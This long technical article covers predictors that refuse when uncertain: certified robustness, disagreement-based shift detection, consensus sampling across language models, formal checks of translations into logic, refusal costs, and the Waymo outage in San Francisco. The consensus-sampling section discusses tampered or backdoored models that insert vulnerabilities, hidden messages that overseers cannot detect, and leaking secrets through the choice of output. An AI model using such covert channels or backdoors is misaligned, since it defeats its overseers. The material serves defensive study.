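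The guarantee for altered images depends on limiting how far an alteration can move an image's representation. Suppose every training image of a cat is at least 0.8 from every training image of a dog in the representation, and the predictor accepts "dog" only within 0.5 of a training dog. An altered cat's representation must then move by at least 0.3 to be accepted as a dog. If a change of size ε to the image can move its representation by at most 10ε, the attacker must make a change of size at least 0.03. In the theorem, the distances hold only with high probability.

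The proof doesn't cover larger changes, and if the classes lie too close together, the lower limit is zero or negative and so rules out nothing. Atienza and colleagues tested the detector on hostile images made with the fast gradient sign method, a simple attack that alters the image in one step. This is a much weaker test than an attack that searches for a way around the detector.

### Training networks to disagree

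The designer can also train a network to disagree with the original, rather than wait for one that disagrees by chance. If the new network does as well as the original on ordinary data but gives a different answer on a new input, the data don't determine the answer for that input.

The Rejectron algorithm does this with a program that finds the best function exactly. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, adapted the idea to networks and decision trees. A covariate shift is a change in the inputs that leaves the relation between inputs and labels as it was, and they call it harmful if it may make the model's predictions worse. Their test, the Detectron, decides whether a small batch of unlabelled inputs shows such a shift:

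1. Train a new version of the deployed classifier to give the right labels on the training data and to contradict the deployed classifier on the batch.
2. Set aside the inputs on which the two disagree, and train another version to contradict the deployed classifier on the rest. Use up to five versions.
3. Record the share of the batch on which at least one version disagreed.
4. Do the same for 100 batches of ordinary inputs that the classifier has not seen. Raise an alarm if the share for the new batch is above the 95th percentile of these results.

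With two labels, contradicting the classifier means giving the other label. With ten, the training target spreads the probability evenly over the nine labels the classifier did not choose. In a batch of 50 inputs, each disagreement has a weight of 1/51, so all 50 together count for less than one training example. Rejectron gives the training examples priority by copying them many times, which is impractical for large datasets.

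The comparison with ordinary batches deals with memorization. A large network trained for long enough can learn to disagree about anything, and Ginsberg and colleagues found that the disagreement rate then approached 100% on both familiar and unfamiliar images. A shift makes disagreement easier to learn on the new inputs than on ordinary ones. The researchers also stopped training when accuracy on held-out ordinary data fell by more than 5%.

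The tests covered three real shifts: newly collected photographs for the CIFAR-10 classes, tissue slides from other hospitals, and heart disease records from other health systems. The table shows how often each method detected the shift in 100 runs, with false alarms held at 5%. The entropy version of the Detectron measures how evenly the averaged predictions are spread over the labels, instead of counting disagreements.

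| Data | Batch size | Disagreement in an ordinary ensemble | Best of seven comparison methods | Detectron, disagreement | Detectron, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 10 | 23% | 33% | 37% | 35% |
| Photographs | 50 | 74% | 74% | 83% | 92% |
| Tissue slides | 10 | 10% | 42% | 97% | 97% |
| Tissue slides | 50 | 13% | 89% | 96% | 100% |
| Heart disease | 10 | 2% | 15% | 24% | 45% |
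| Heart disease | 50 | 32% | 98% | 82% | 100% |

The tissue slides show most clearly why sampling is weaker than searching. Networks trained in the ordinary way mostly agreed on slides from the other hospitals, so counting their disagreements detected the shift in only 13% of runs with 50 slides. Networks trained to disagree detected it in 96%.

The test evaluates a batch rather than a single answer, but the networks could also be used to refuse individual inputs. On the photographs, accuracy on the images where all versions agreed rose as the researchers added versions, which suggests that the early disagreements were on images the classifier would have got wrong. This measured improvement does not guarantee that every answer given will be correct.

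Failing to find a dissenting network is weak evidence that none exists, because training finds a good solution but not necessarily the best one. The search also can't find a function outside the model class, and Ginsberg and colleagues warn that the test may miss harmful shifts when that class is poorly specified. A designer whose system answers whenever the search fails is therefore assuming that the search is strong enough to find dissent where it exists, much as someone who trusts a detector assumes that attackers can't evade it.

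For whole networks, the available methods provide evidence of agreement but not proof. Exact checks work for models that are linear in their learned parameters, and for the last stage of a network whose other stages stay fixed.

### Consensus sampling

Agreement is also hard to check in generative models, because a request can have many acceptable outputs. If two models each write a good program for the same task, the programs will almost never match character for character. A system that answers only when the outputs are identical would refuse nearly every time.

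*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) compares the probabilities that different models assign to the same output. A language model can calculate how likely it would be to produce any given text, including text that another model wrote. If one model writes a program and a second model would have written it with similar probability, the program is unlikely to contain something that only a malicious model would add.

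Their algorithm takes k models, a number s of models that the designer assumes are safe, and a limit R on the number of attempts. It doesn't need to know which models are the safe ones. For a given prompt, it works as follows:

1. Pick one of the k models at random and let it produce an output y.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the k models gives to y.
3. Return y with probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these probabilities divided by the average of all k.
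4. If it does not return y, start again. After R failed attempts, refuse.

Suppose there are two models, with s = 1, and the prompt asks for a short program. Programs A, B and C are sound, and program V has a hidden vulnerability. Model 1 is safe, but an attacker has tampered with model 2.

| Program | Model 1 | Model 2 | Average | Smaller of the two | Chance of acceptance if drawn | Chance of being returned per attempt |
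|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 20% | 40% | 20% | 50% | 20% |
| B | 39.9% | 0% | 19.95% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| C | 0% | 30% | 15% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| V | 0.1% | 50% | 25.05% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

Picking a model at random would return the vulnerable program a quarter of the time. The algorithm draws that program equally often but almost always discards it, because model 1 would hardly ever write it. The algorithm also discards the sound programs B and C, because it can't distinguish a good program that only one model would write from a malicious one.

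Each attempt returns an output with probability 20.1%, the sum of the last column. With ten attempts, the algorithm refuses with probability 0.799¹⁰, or 10.6%, and returns V with probability 0.44%. With 30 attempts, it refuses with probability 0.12% and returns V with probability 0.50%.

### The risk bound and what it counts

In one attempt, the chance of returning a particular output is the average of the s smallest probabilities. This can't exceed the average over the s safe models, whichever ones they are. Adding up over all unsafe outputs and over R attempts gives

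Pr(unsafe output) ≤ R × (average risk of the s safest models).

In the example, the limit is 1% for ten attempts. The bound holds for every prompt and every set of unsafe outputs, so the designer doesn't have to define what counts as unsafe. This matters for harms that inspection can't reveal, such as messages that a model has hidden in ordinary text. Kalai and colleagues cite proofs that no overseer, however capable, can reliably find such messages.

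The guarantee here depends on the assumption that s of the k models are safe, instead of on realizability. If all the models produce harmful output for a prompt, so does the algorithm. An attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in more than k − s models, which may be difficult if different companies trained them. Jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, are a greater problem because some work on many models at once, and models that share a weakness agree on the wrong output, as the image classifiers do.

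The size of the safe models' risk also matters. In the talk *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai (2025) gave the example of a model with a 5% chance of being jailbroken. Multiplying this risk by ten gives a limit of 50%, which is too high to be useful. The method suits harms that a safe model would almost never cause, such as deliberately inserting a vulnerability.

As in PQ learning, the bound limits errors as a share of all requests, so the error rate among the answers can still be high. Suppose the attacker makes model 2 return V every time. V is then the only program that both models could have written. With ten attempts, the algorithm refuses 99% of the time and returns V the other 1%, which is within the limit even though every answer contains the vulnerability.

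More attempts make the algorithm answer more often but don't change the mix of answers. If Z is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, the unsafe share of answers is at most the average risk of the safe models divided by Z. This limit is 0.5% in the first example, where Z is 20.1%, and 100% in the second, where Z is 0.1%. A designer can estimate Z by running many attempts on the same prompt and discard answers when Z is very small.

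The algorithm refuses with probability (1 − Z)ᴿ, so it is useful only if the models overlap. If more than half the models are safe, an adversary who controls the others can't force constant refusals. For example, suppose two of three models are safe and overlap by 20%, which is the sum over all outputs of the smaller of the two probabilities they assign to each. Z is then at least half of that, 10%, whatever probabilities the third model assigns. With R = 30 attempts, the chance of refusal is below 4.3%.

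Long outputs are the main obstacle. Suppose two safe models match except that, at each word, each has a 1% chance of choosing a word the other would never use. Their overlap on a text of 1,000 words is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. Getting an answer 63% of the time would take about 23,000 attempts, and the risk bound would grow by the same factor. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that harmless models may overlap very little, and they cite earlier experiments that found this even for models trained in the same way. One of their suggestions is to have a small, trusted model write every answer with short hints from larger models, so that the outputs come from similar distributions, but they leave testing this to future work.

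A tampered model can also leak secrets by influencing which candidate output the algorithm returns. Each response can convey up to log₂(R + 1) bits, where R is the number of attempts. With ten attempts, that is about 3.5 bits per response, so a hundred responses could in principle carry 346 bits, more than a typical 256-bit encryption key.

Kalai and colleagues prove that any other rule with the same or a lower chance of refusal must allow a higher worst-case risk relative to the s safest models. This is the counterpart of the optimality proof for the unanimity principle.

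### Translating the same sentence several times

For some generated outputs, a program can check whether two versions mean the same thing. The main example is formulas in logic. Translating ordinary language into these formulas is a form of the task Khani and colleagues studied, which was turning ordinary language into something a computer can evaluate. Today's systems use large language models to translate and a solver, a program that decides whether formulas are consistent, to compare the results.

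Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a system of this kind for checking chatbots' answers against written rules. According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, several language models independently translate a question and its answer into logic. The confidence score is the share of models whose translations are equivalent. If the score falls below a threshold the customer sets, the system reports the text as ambiguous and lists at most two competing interpretations. Otherwise, a solver checks the translated claim against the rules. Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025), in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, also formalize a statement several times and cross-check the results.

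The solver's verdict is correct if the translation is, but models can agree on a wrong translation. Suppose a rule grants parental leave to full-time employees with more than 12 months of service, and an employee writes that she works full time and has been there for 18 weeks. A model that ignores the unit records 18 months. If only one model does this, the disagreement may trigger a warning, but if all of them do, the confidence is 100% and the solver proves that she is eligible when she isn't.

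The translation may also omit parts of a text. In an example from AWS, a student claims the right to hand in homework late because of a fake doctor's note. If the rules have no variable for whether a note is genuine, the system may find the claim valid. It will probably list "fake doctor's note" as untranslated, but that only helps if somebody reads the list.

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses. This is the seller's best-case figure, and AWS gives it without saying what share of texts the system reports as ambiguous. Customers can raise accuracy by setting a higher threshold and accepting more refusals, so the figure means little on its own.

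Other researchers check one model against itself. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett translate a sentence into logic, back into English, and into logic again, then test whether the two formulas are equivalent. They tried this on two Texas legal codes. They rightly describe a match as evidence of a faithful translation, not proof. If the first translation leaves out an exception in the law, the English made from it will too, and the two formulas will match. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) uses a similar round trip, and treats translations that are not equivalent as a sign that the requirement itself is ambiguous.

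A check is more informative if its errors have a different source from the model's. *FOL-Proof* (2026) compares the language model's formula with formulas that a deterministic program derives from a linguistic analysis of the sentence, and keeps only translations that match. The program can also make mistakes, but they are less likely to be the same as the language model's.

Acar and Goldweber (2026), in *Safe Autoformalization*, measured how often agreement picks a bad translation. They used statements about the security of AWS systems and had experts judge 20 cases. A formula was unsafe if enforcing it would allow something the statement forbids. Choosing the largest group of equivalent formulas gave an unsafe result in five of the 20 cases, and asking a language model to choose the most consistent candidate did so in two. Neither method requires all candidates to agree, so the results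 don't show how often a unanimous group would be wrong, but they do show that the most common translation is unreliable when security depends on it.

Their own method does not need the translations to agree. For example, the statement "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated" has several candidate formulas. One requires both sides to prove their identity with certificates and the request to carry a signed token for payments. A weaker one requires only the certificates, and the weakest accepts any valid credentials. A solver orders the candidates by strictness, and the search starts with the strictest and moves toward more lenient ones. At each step, a language model judges whether the *additional* requests that the next formula would allow still satisfy the statement, and the search stops at the first "no".

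If the model wrongly answers "no", the system enforces a rule that is stricter than necessary but still safe. Only a wrong "yes" can let a violation through. The candidates always include a formula that nothing satisfies, so the system has a safe starting point even if every translation is bad.

The method also produces a formula for the cases on which the candidates disagree, and these cases serve as the disagreement region. If one of the three candidates above is the right reading, a request with certificates and a payment token is acceptable and a request without credentials is not, because all three candidates agree on both. Whether a request with only an ordinary password is acceptable depends on which reading is right, so the system can ask the rule's author about that case.

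None of the 20 formulas chosen this way was unsafe. When Acar and Goldweber had the same language model judge each candidate as a whole, without the ordering, five of the 20 results were unsafe, and in another six cases the model rejected every candidate. The ordering improved both safety and coverage, but 20 cases without an error are compatible with a true error rate of up to 14%. On a further 152 statements, the researchers inspected only the results another language model flagged and confirmed three unsafe formulas, so the real number may be higher.

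## Using such predictors where errors are costly

An operator who has to choose between a predictor that often refuses and one that sometimes errs can compare what they cost. As in Chow's rule, let an error cost e and a refusal r. If a predictor errs on a share p of all requests and refuses a share q, its average cost per request is

pe + qr.

The choice then depends on the ratio e/r.

### The break-even point on GeoQuery

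On the GeoQuery test, Khani and colleagues' predictor made no errors and refused 41% of the questions, so its average cost was 0.41r. The best competing system answered everything and got 8.9% wrong, at a cost of 0.089e. Refusing is cheaper when

e/r > 0.41/0.089, or about 4.6.

This matches the earlier figure of 3.6, which was the harm of an error relative to the benefit of a right answer. The loss from an error is one unit larger here because the user also goes without the right answer.

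Now suppose an attacker sends some of the requests and always makes the competing system err, but can only make the unanimous one refuse.

| Share of requests from the attacker | Cost with refusals | Cost when answering everything | Break-even e/r |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.41r | 0.089e | 4.6 |
| 10% | 0.469r | 0.180e | 2.6 |
| 50% | 0.705r | 0.545e | 1.3 |

These numbers illustrate the method but don't establish which system was better, because the two were not strictly comparable. Also, although the observed error rate was zero, the test results are compatible with a true rate as high as 1.8% of answers. At that rate, the break-even without an attacker would rise to 5.2.

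The rows with an attacker assume realizability, meaning that the true function is in the model class. If it isn't, and the attacker finds a question that every candidate gets wrong, each attacked request costs e in both systems. These requests then cancel out of the comparison, and the break-even returns to 4.6 however many the attacker sends.

The error-free predictor is harder to justify when the alternative makes few errors even against an adversary. In the earlier case of two harmful windows, the nearest-neighbour strategy makes at most two errors and can avoid nearly a million refusals. Leaving injected inputs aside, the error-free predictor is then better only if one error is worse than about 500,000 refusals. With a single threshold, it avoids all errors with very few refusals.

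### What happens after a refusal

The cost r depends on what happens after a refusal. Khani and colleagues suggest using their predictor as a first filter in critical applications and passing the refused questions to people. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) train a model either to predict or to pass the case to an expert, taking that expert's strengths into account. They tested this on photographs, offensive language and chest X-rays, using simulated experts for the X-rays.

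People make mistakes too. If an expert's time costs c and the expert errs on a share h of the refused cases, then

r = c + he.

On GeoQuery, if the expert gets 5% of the refused questions wrong (h = 5%), refusing is worthwhile once the loss from an error exceeds about six times the cost of the expert's time. If h is above 22%, refusing is never worthwhile, because the expert makes more errors on the refused questions than the competing system makes on the whole test. h may be higher than the expert's usual error rate, since the refused questions may be harder than average.

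A slower method can also answer some of the questions that a faster one refuses. The row-space test refuses the one-word question "Ohio", but the integer program answers it. A system can run the row-space test first and solve integer programs only for the questions that the test refuses. Both methods rely on the same assumption, so the combination keeps the guarantee.

The remaining option is a safe default, an action that is acceptable whichever candidate is true. For example, a website can hold back a doubtful image. Withholding a drug is a safe default only if the patient can do without it, so it doesn't work for a patient who needs an antibiotic.

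A moving vehicle may have no safe default when its predictor declines to answer. Goel and colleagues suggest that a self-driving car hand over to the driver in unfamiliar weather, but a robotaxi has no driver, and at 50 km/h it covers about 14 metres every second while it waits for help. Braking can also be wrong. The car must brake hard if the object ahead is a child, but doing so may cause a crash if the object is a plastic bag and a lorry is close behind. Refusing to decide doesn't keep the car safe in both cases, so it has to slow down earlier, while some manoeuvre is still safe either way.

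### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Fortune (2025) reported that some of Waymo's robotaxis stopped in the middle of intersections, forcing other cars to swerve around them.

Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes asks a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo explains in a document on the website of California's utilities regulator that the car then waits for a response, which usually comes promptly. On the day of the San Francisco outage, requests rose far above normal from about 5 pm and responses slowed. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports Waymo's statement that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals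 that day, but that a "concentrated spike" in requests caused delays and added to the congestion.

Much of this burden fell on other people. According to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026), the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive at 5:46 pm that a car was blocking a fire truck on its way to an active fire. A post at Stanford CIS, a research centre on law and technology, notes that some stopped robotaxis blocked others, so the order in which agents freed them could matter. Waymo suspended service at 6 pm. Smart Cities Dive quotes the company as saying that it had the cars pull over and park, then returned them to depots in waves.

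Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the gridlock mainly to the scale of the outage and the number of disabled lights. That may well be right, but the fallback was still inadequate, because a fallback for unusual conditions has to work when many cars meet them at once. The formula pe + qr treats r, the harm per refusal, as fixed, but here that harm grew as refusals accumulated.

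Staffing may explain this. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide at any given time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43 (Waymo, 2026). That can be plenty when requests come at unrelated times. But if each response took 30 seconds, the agents could handle only 140 requests a minute. If one car in ten sent a request in the same minute, the last of the 300 would wait more than two minutes, even if every agent on duty worldwide were assigned to that city.

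Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told Reuters (via Cyprus Mail) that the federal government should require backup remote operations for such failures. Waymo also announced an update that would let its cars cross dark intersections "more decisively". This reduces refusals, so the operator has to check whether errors increase. The update addressed only one kind of unfamiliar situation. Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, reports that the company paused service in San Francisco again in November 2026, after several cars failed to get through flooded streets in a storm and caused traffic jams.

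### Flooding the reviewers

The spike in San Francisco was unplanned, but an attacker can cause one deliberately. Goel and colleagues don't penalize the learner for refusing injected inputs, though they mention penalizing these refusals as a natural extension. When people review every refusal, the operator needs reviewers for these too.

When a predictor avoids errors by refusing many requests, an attacker can more easily overwhelm the reviewers who handle the refusals. For example, if a service gets 1,000 ordinary requests an hour and the predictor refuses 41% of them, reviewers who can handle 500 cases an hour have 410 from ordinary use. An attacker who adds just over 90 refused requests an hour makes the backlog grow for as long as the attack lasts. If the predictor refused only 5% of ordinary requests, the attacker would need to add more than 450.

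The attacker doesn't need to understand the model well, because an unknown word is enough to make a unanimous predictor refuse a question. Ordinary users with refused requests then wait in the same review queue as the attacker's requests, and tired reviewers make more mistakes. The operator may also give in and let the system answer more often, so an attack on coverage can end up reducing precision.

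Several things can limit the damage:

- The operator can restrict the number of reviews for each account or charge for them. This works only if attackers can't open new accounts cheaply.
- Reviewers can take cases from each sender in turn, so that one sender can't delay everybody else.
- The predictor can learn from each review. This limits the number of refusals an attacker can force from the linear-system predictor, but not from one that works with windows.
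- A default can apply when the queue is full. A website that publishes unreviewed images gives spammers a reason to fill the queue, so it should hold them back, although rivals can then delay legitimate images.

An attacker can also interfere with the decision to refuse. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (2025) introduces an untargeted and a targeted attack on systems that pass some cases to experts, and both attacks made existing systems much worse. The paper also proposes a more robust training method and proves that it is consistent, which roughly means that doing well on the training objective leads to a good rule for assigning cases. Consistency is weaker than a guarantee that every answer is right.

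### Certifying some of the answers

Khani and colleagues also suggest running a conventional system on every question and using their method to certify the 59% of answers it can. Users then always get an answer and know which ones come with a proof.

Errors can still occur in the other 41% of questions. If the conventional system got all 165 certified questions right, its 25 errors all fell among the 115 uncertified ones, an error rate of 22%. A user who heard that the system was right 91% of the time would trust those answers too much. An attacker would send only questions that the method can't certify, for which the conventional system offers no guarantee.

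Certification is still useful because it lets users decide whether to accept an uncertified answer. With a 22% error rate, an uncertified answer is worth taking if an error is less than 4.6 times as bad as a refusal. Someone settling a bet about a river can accept it, while someone planning a dam can consult an expert. This advantage disappears if the answers go into another program that ignores the certificates, or if people stop checking the certificates, as they might after months in which most uncertified answers turned out fine.

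### Refusals that fall on particular groups

A predictor refuses most often where it has little data, so an acceptable overall refusal rate can hide a high rate for a small group. Suppose a drug has a separate safe threshold for each of two groups of patients, and the training data contain 950 results from the larger group and 50 from the smaller. The calculation for thresholds gives a probability of refusing the next patient of 2/951, or 0.2%, in the larger group and 2/51, or 3.9%, in the smaller. The overall rate is 0.4%, but the predictor refuses patients in the smaller group about 19 times as often as those in the larger group.

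Goldwasser and colleagues warn against using their own method in such cases. Their example is software that classifies a person's gender from a photograph. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found in 2018 that commercial programs that do this were highly inaccurate on dark-skinned faces, probably because the developers had trained them mostly on light-skinned ones. A predictor with a reject option might replace those errors with refusals, but Goldwasser and colleagues point out that refusing more often for some groups than for others can also do harm. They recommend collecting more diverse training data even if it costs more, or in some cases not using machine learning at all.

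These predictors can have perfect precision and satisfy their guarantee on refusals while refusing one group far more often than others. The guarantee limits refusals over the whole training distribution, so a group that makes up 5% of that distribution can have a refusal rate 20 times the overall one. If a group is missing from the training data, the predictor can refuse all of its members without exceeding the limit. An adversary who selects the training examples can cause this deliberately.

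When a predictor refuses to answer more often for a smaller group of patients, the harm depends on what happens after a refusal. A refusal that sends a patient to a specialist within the hour may be better than an automatic answer, but one that adds three weeks of waiting is worse. Operators should therefore measure both refusal rates and waiting times for each group. Evening out the rates by refusing more patients in the larger group would not help anyone.

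### Asking for help when an error is irreversible

Average loss is the wrong measure if one error can do harm that cannot be undone. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that may ask a mentor what to do before it acts. The paper uses "catastrophe" for any irreparable harm, including a serious medical error or a car crash.

Let μₜ be the chance that the agent's action in round t avoids catastrophe, given that none has happened before. The chance of getting through all T rounds is the product

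μ₁ × μ₂ × ... × μ_T.

The agent's regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's. The total regret has to approach zero as T grows, while the number of questions grows more slowly than T. A small average risk is not enough, because at 0.1% per round the chance of surviving a million rounds is below 1 in 10⁴³⁴.

In general, no agent can meet both requirements. Plaut and colleagues divide the inputs into many sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other carries a tiny risk, and the safe action in one section gives no information about the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million rounds, and a wrong action carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000. An agent that asks its mentor 1,000 questions has to guess in at least 9,000 sections, and it gets about half of them wrong. It therefore takes around 450,000 wrong actions and has about a 1 in 77,000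 chance of surviving, while the mentor would certainly survive.

The positive result needs several assumptions. The mentor's policy must belong to a known class, as in realizability. The mentor should also be almost always safe, because the agent only learns to be about as safe as the mentor, and Plaut and colleagues suggest avoiding the application altogether if no such mentor exists. The most distinctive assumption is *local generalization*. If m(x) is the mentor's action for input x, then for some constant L and all inputs x and x′,

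|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′).

Copying what the mentor did in a similar case adds little risk. For example, spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray probably carry a similar risk of cancer.

In each round, the algorithm works as follows:

1. With a small fixed probability, ask the mentor, and reduce the weight of every policy that disagrees with the reply.
2. Otherwise, draw a policy at random according to the weights and see which action it proposes.
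3. Look for the nearest earlier input on which the agent asked because it was unfamiliar and the mentor took that same action. If it is farther away than a set distance, ask the mentor. If not, take the action.

The first step keeps the number of wrong actions small. The distance check ensures that each one adds at most L times the set distance to the risk, so the total added risk is at most that amount multiplied by the number of wrong actions. Unlike the unanimity principle, which allows no wrong actions, this method allows some but makes each nearly harmless.

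If every departure from the mentor's action were fatal, local generalization would fail and the agent would have to avoid all mistakes. Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent that rarely asks the mentor for help cannot do this in general, even with a finite VC dimension. Their proof is consistent with the earlier results on windows.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the method to settings where the agent's actions affect which situations it meets later. Under some older definitions, an agent that crashes its car at the start and then does as well as possible with the wreck has no regret. They instead compare the agent's whole run with what would have happened if the mentor had acted throughout, so the crash counts in full. The agent must also earn nearly as much reward as the mentor, so it can't meet the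 standard by doing nothing.

The bounds depend heavily on n, the number of dimensions needed to describe an input. For a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, they give:

| Dimensions | Questions, 2024 paper | Added risk, 2024 paper | Questions, 2025 paper | Added risk, 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 0.01 | 32,000 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 373,000 | 0.14 | 178,000 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 720,000 | 0.52 | 534,000 | 0.53 |

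With ten dimensions, the agent may ask in more than half of all rounds and still have little protection, because familiar examples have to cover the space of inputs and the number needed grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The 2025 paper acknowledges that its algorithm "is not ready for practical usage" and suggests that initial data could considerably reduce the number of questions.

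The algorithm also needs exact distances between inputs, which amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and nobody has one. Both papers also restrict the adversary. For classes with a finite VC dimension, such as thresholds, the main theorems require inputs that are not too concentrated, so they don't cover an attacker who keeps sending the same dose. The adversary may choose inputs freely if the class has a finite Littlestone dimension, and the 2024 paper also allows this for a few other classes. Finally, the guarantees assume that the mentor always replies before the agent has to act, an assumption that failed in San Francisco.

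### Error and refusal rates in use

To apply the cost formula to a deployed system, an operator needs its error rate and its refusal rate under the same conditions, but companies often publish other figures. Waymo's figure of 7,000 crossings is not enough to calculate either rate. The refusal rate also requires the number of confirmation requests, and the error rate requires the number of crossings that went wrong. Amazon's accuracy figure for its automated reasoning checks is also not enough to calculate both rates.

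Staffing gives a rough upper limit on how often robotaxis send requests for help. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work a total of 11,760 hours a week, and Waymo's cars provide over 400,000 rides in that time. If each request took one minute, the agents could handle at most about 1.8 requests per ride. The actual rate could be far lower.

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies for more direct figures. His office's report lists them as Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. In one of his 14 questions, he asked how often the vehicles call for remote assistance and in what share of cases the human input changes the driving. The second figure helps show whether the car's refusals to decide alone are useful. If remote agents almost always confirm what the car had planned, it could probably have gone ahead without asking.

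In the inquiry, all seven companies claimed that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice from a remote operator. Senator Markey's office doubts this, citing a federal investigation of an incident involving a Waymo car. If a car can follow bad advice, the calculation for driving should also include the expert's error rate h.

### What an assurance argument has to answer

Anyone who claims that such a system is safe enough to use has to say who chooses the inputs. Besides attackers, ordinary users and programs can search for errors without meaning to. A nurse does this by rewording a refused question until the system answers, and a program does it by comparing many options. Under realizability, a unanimous predictor stays correct however often the nurse tries. For a system with a typical-case guarantee, the operator would have to test the reworded questions too, because they no longer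 come from the tested distribution.

The argument also has to include the assumption that the guarantee depends on, stated so that an expert in the field can dispute it. A pharmacist can't check "the model is well-specified" but can check "if one dose is harmful, every larger dose is too", and would soon think of antibiotics as a counterexample. The guarantee for conformal prediction depends on exchangeability, and the guarantee for an agent that asks for help depends partly on a safe mentor who replies in time.

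Finally, somebody has to notice if the assumption fails. Routine review covers only the refused cases, but a false assumption causes errors in the answered ones, so the operator also needs to send reviewers a random sample of answers. Suppose a hospital's system gives 10,000 answers a day, one in 1,000 is wrong, and reviewers check 100 a day. They need 30 days for a 95% chance of finding at least one error, and by then the system has given about 300 wrong answers. If an attacker repeats one bad question until it makes up 5% of the answers, reviewers will probably find it on the first day. If an attacker needs only one wrong answer, reviewers will almost certainly not check it, so the argument against that attacker depends entirely on the assumption being true.
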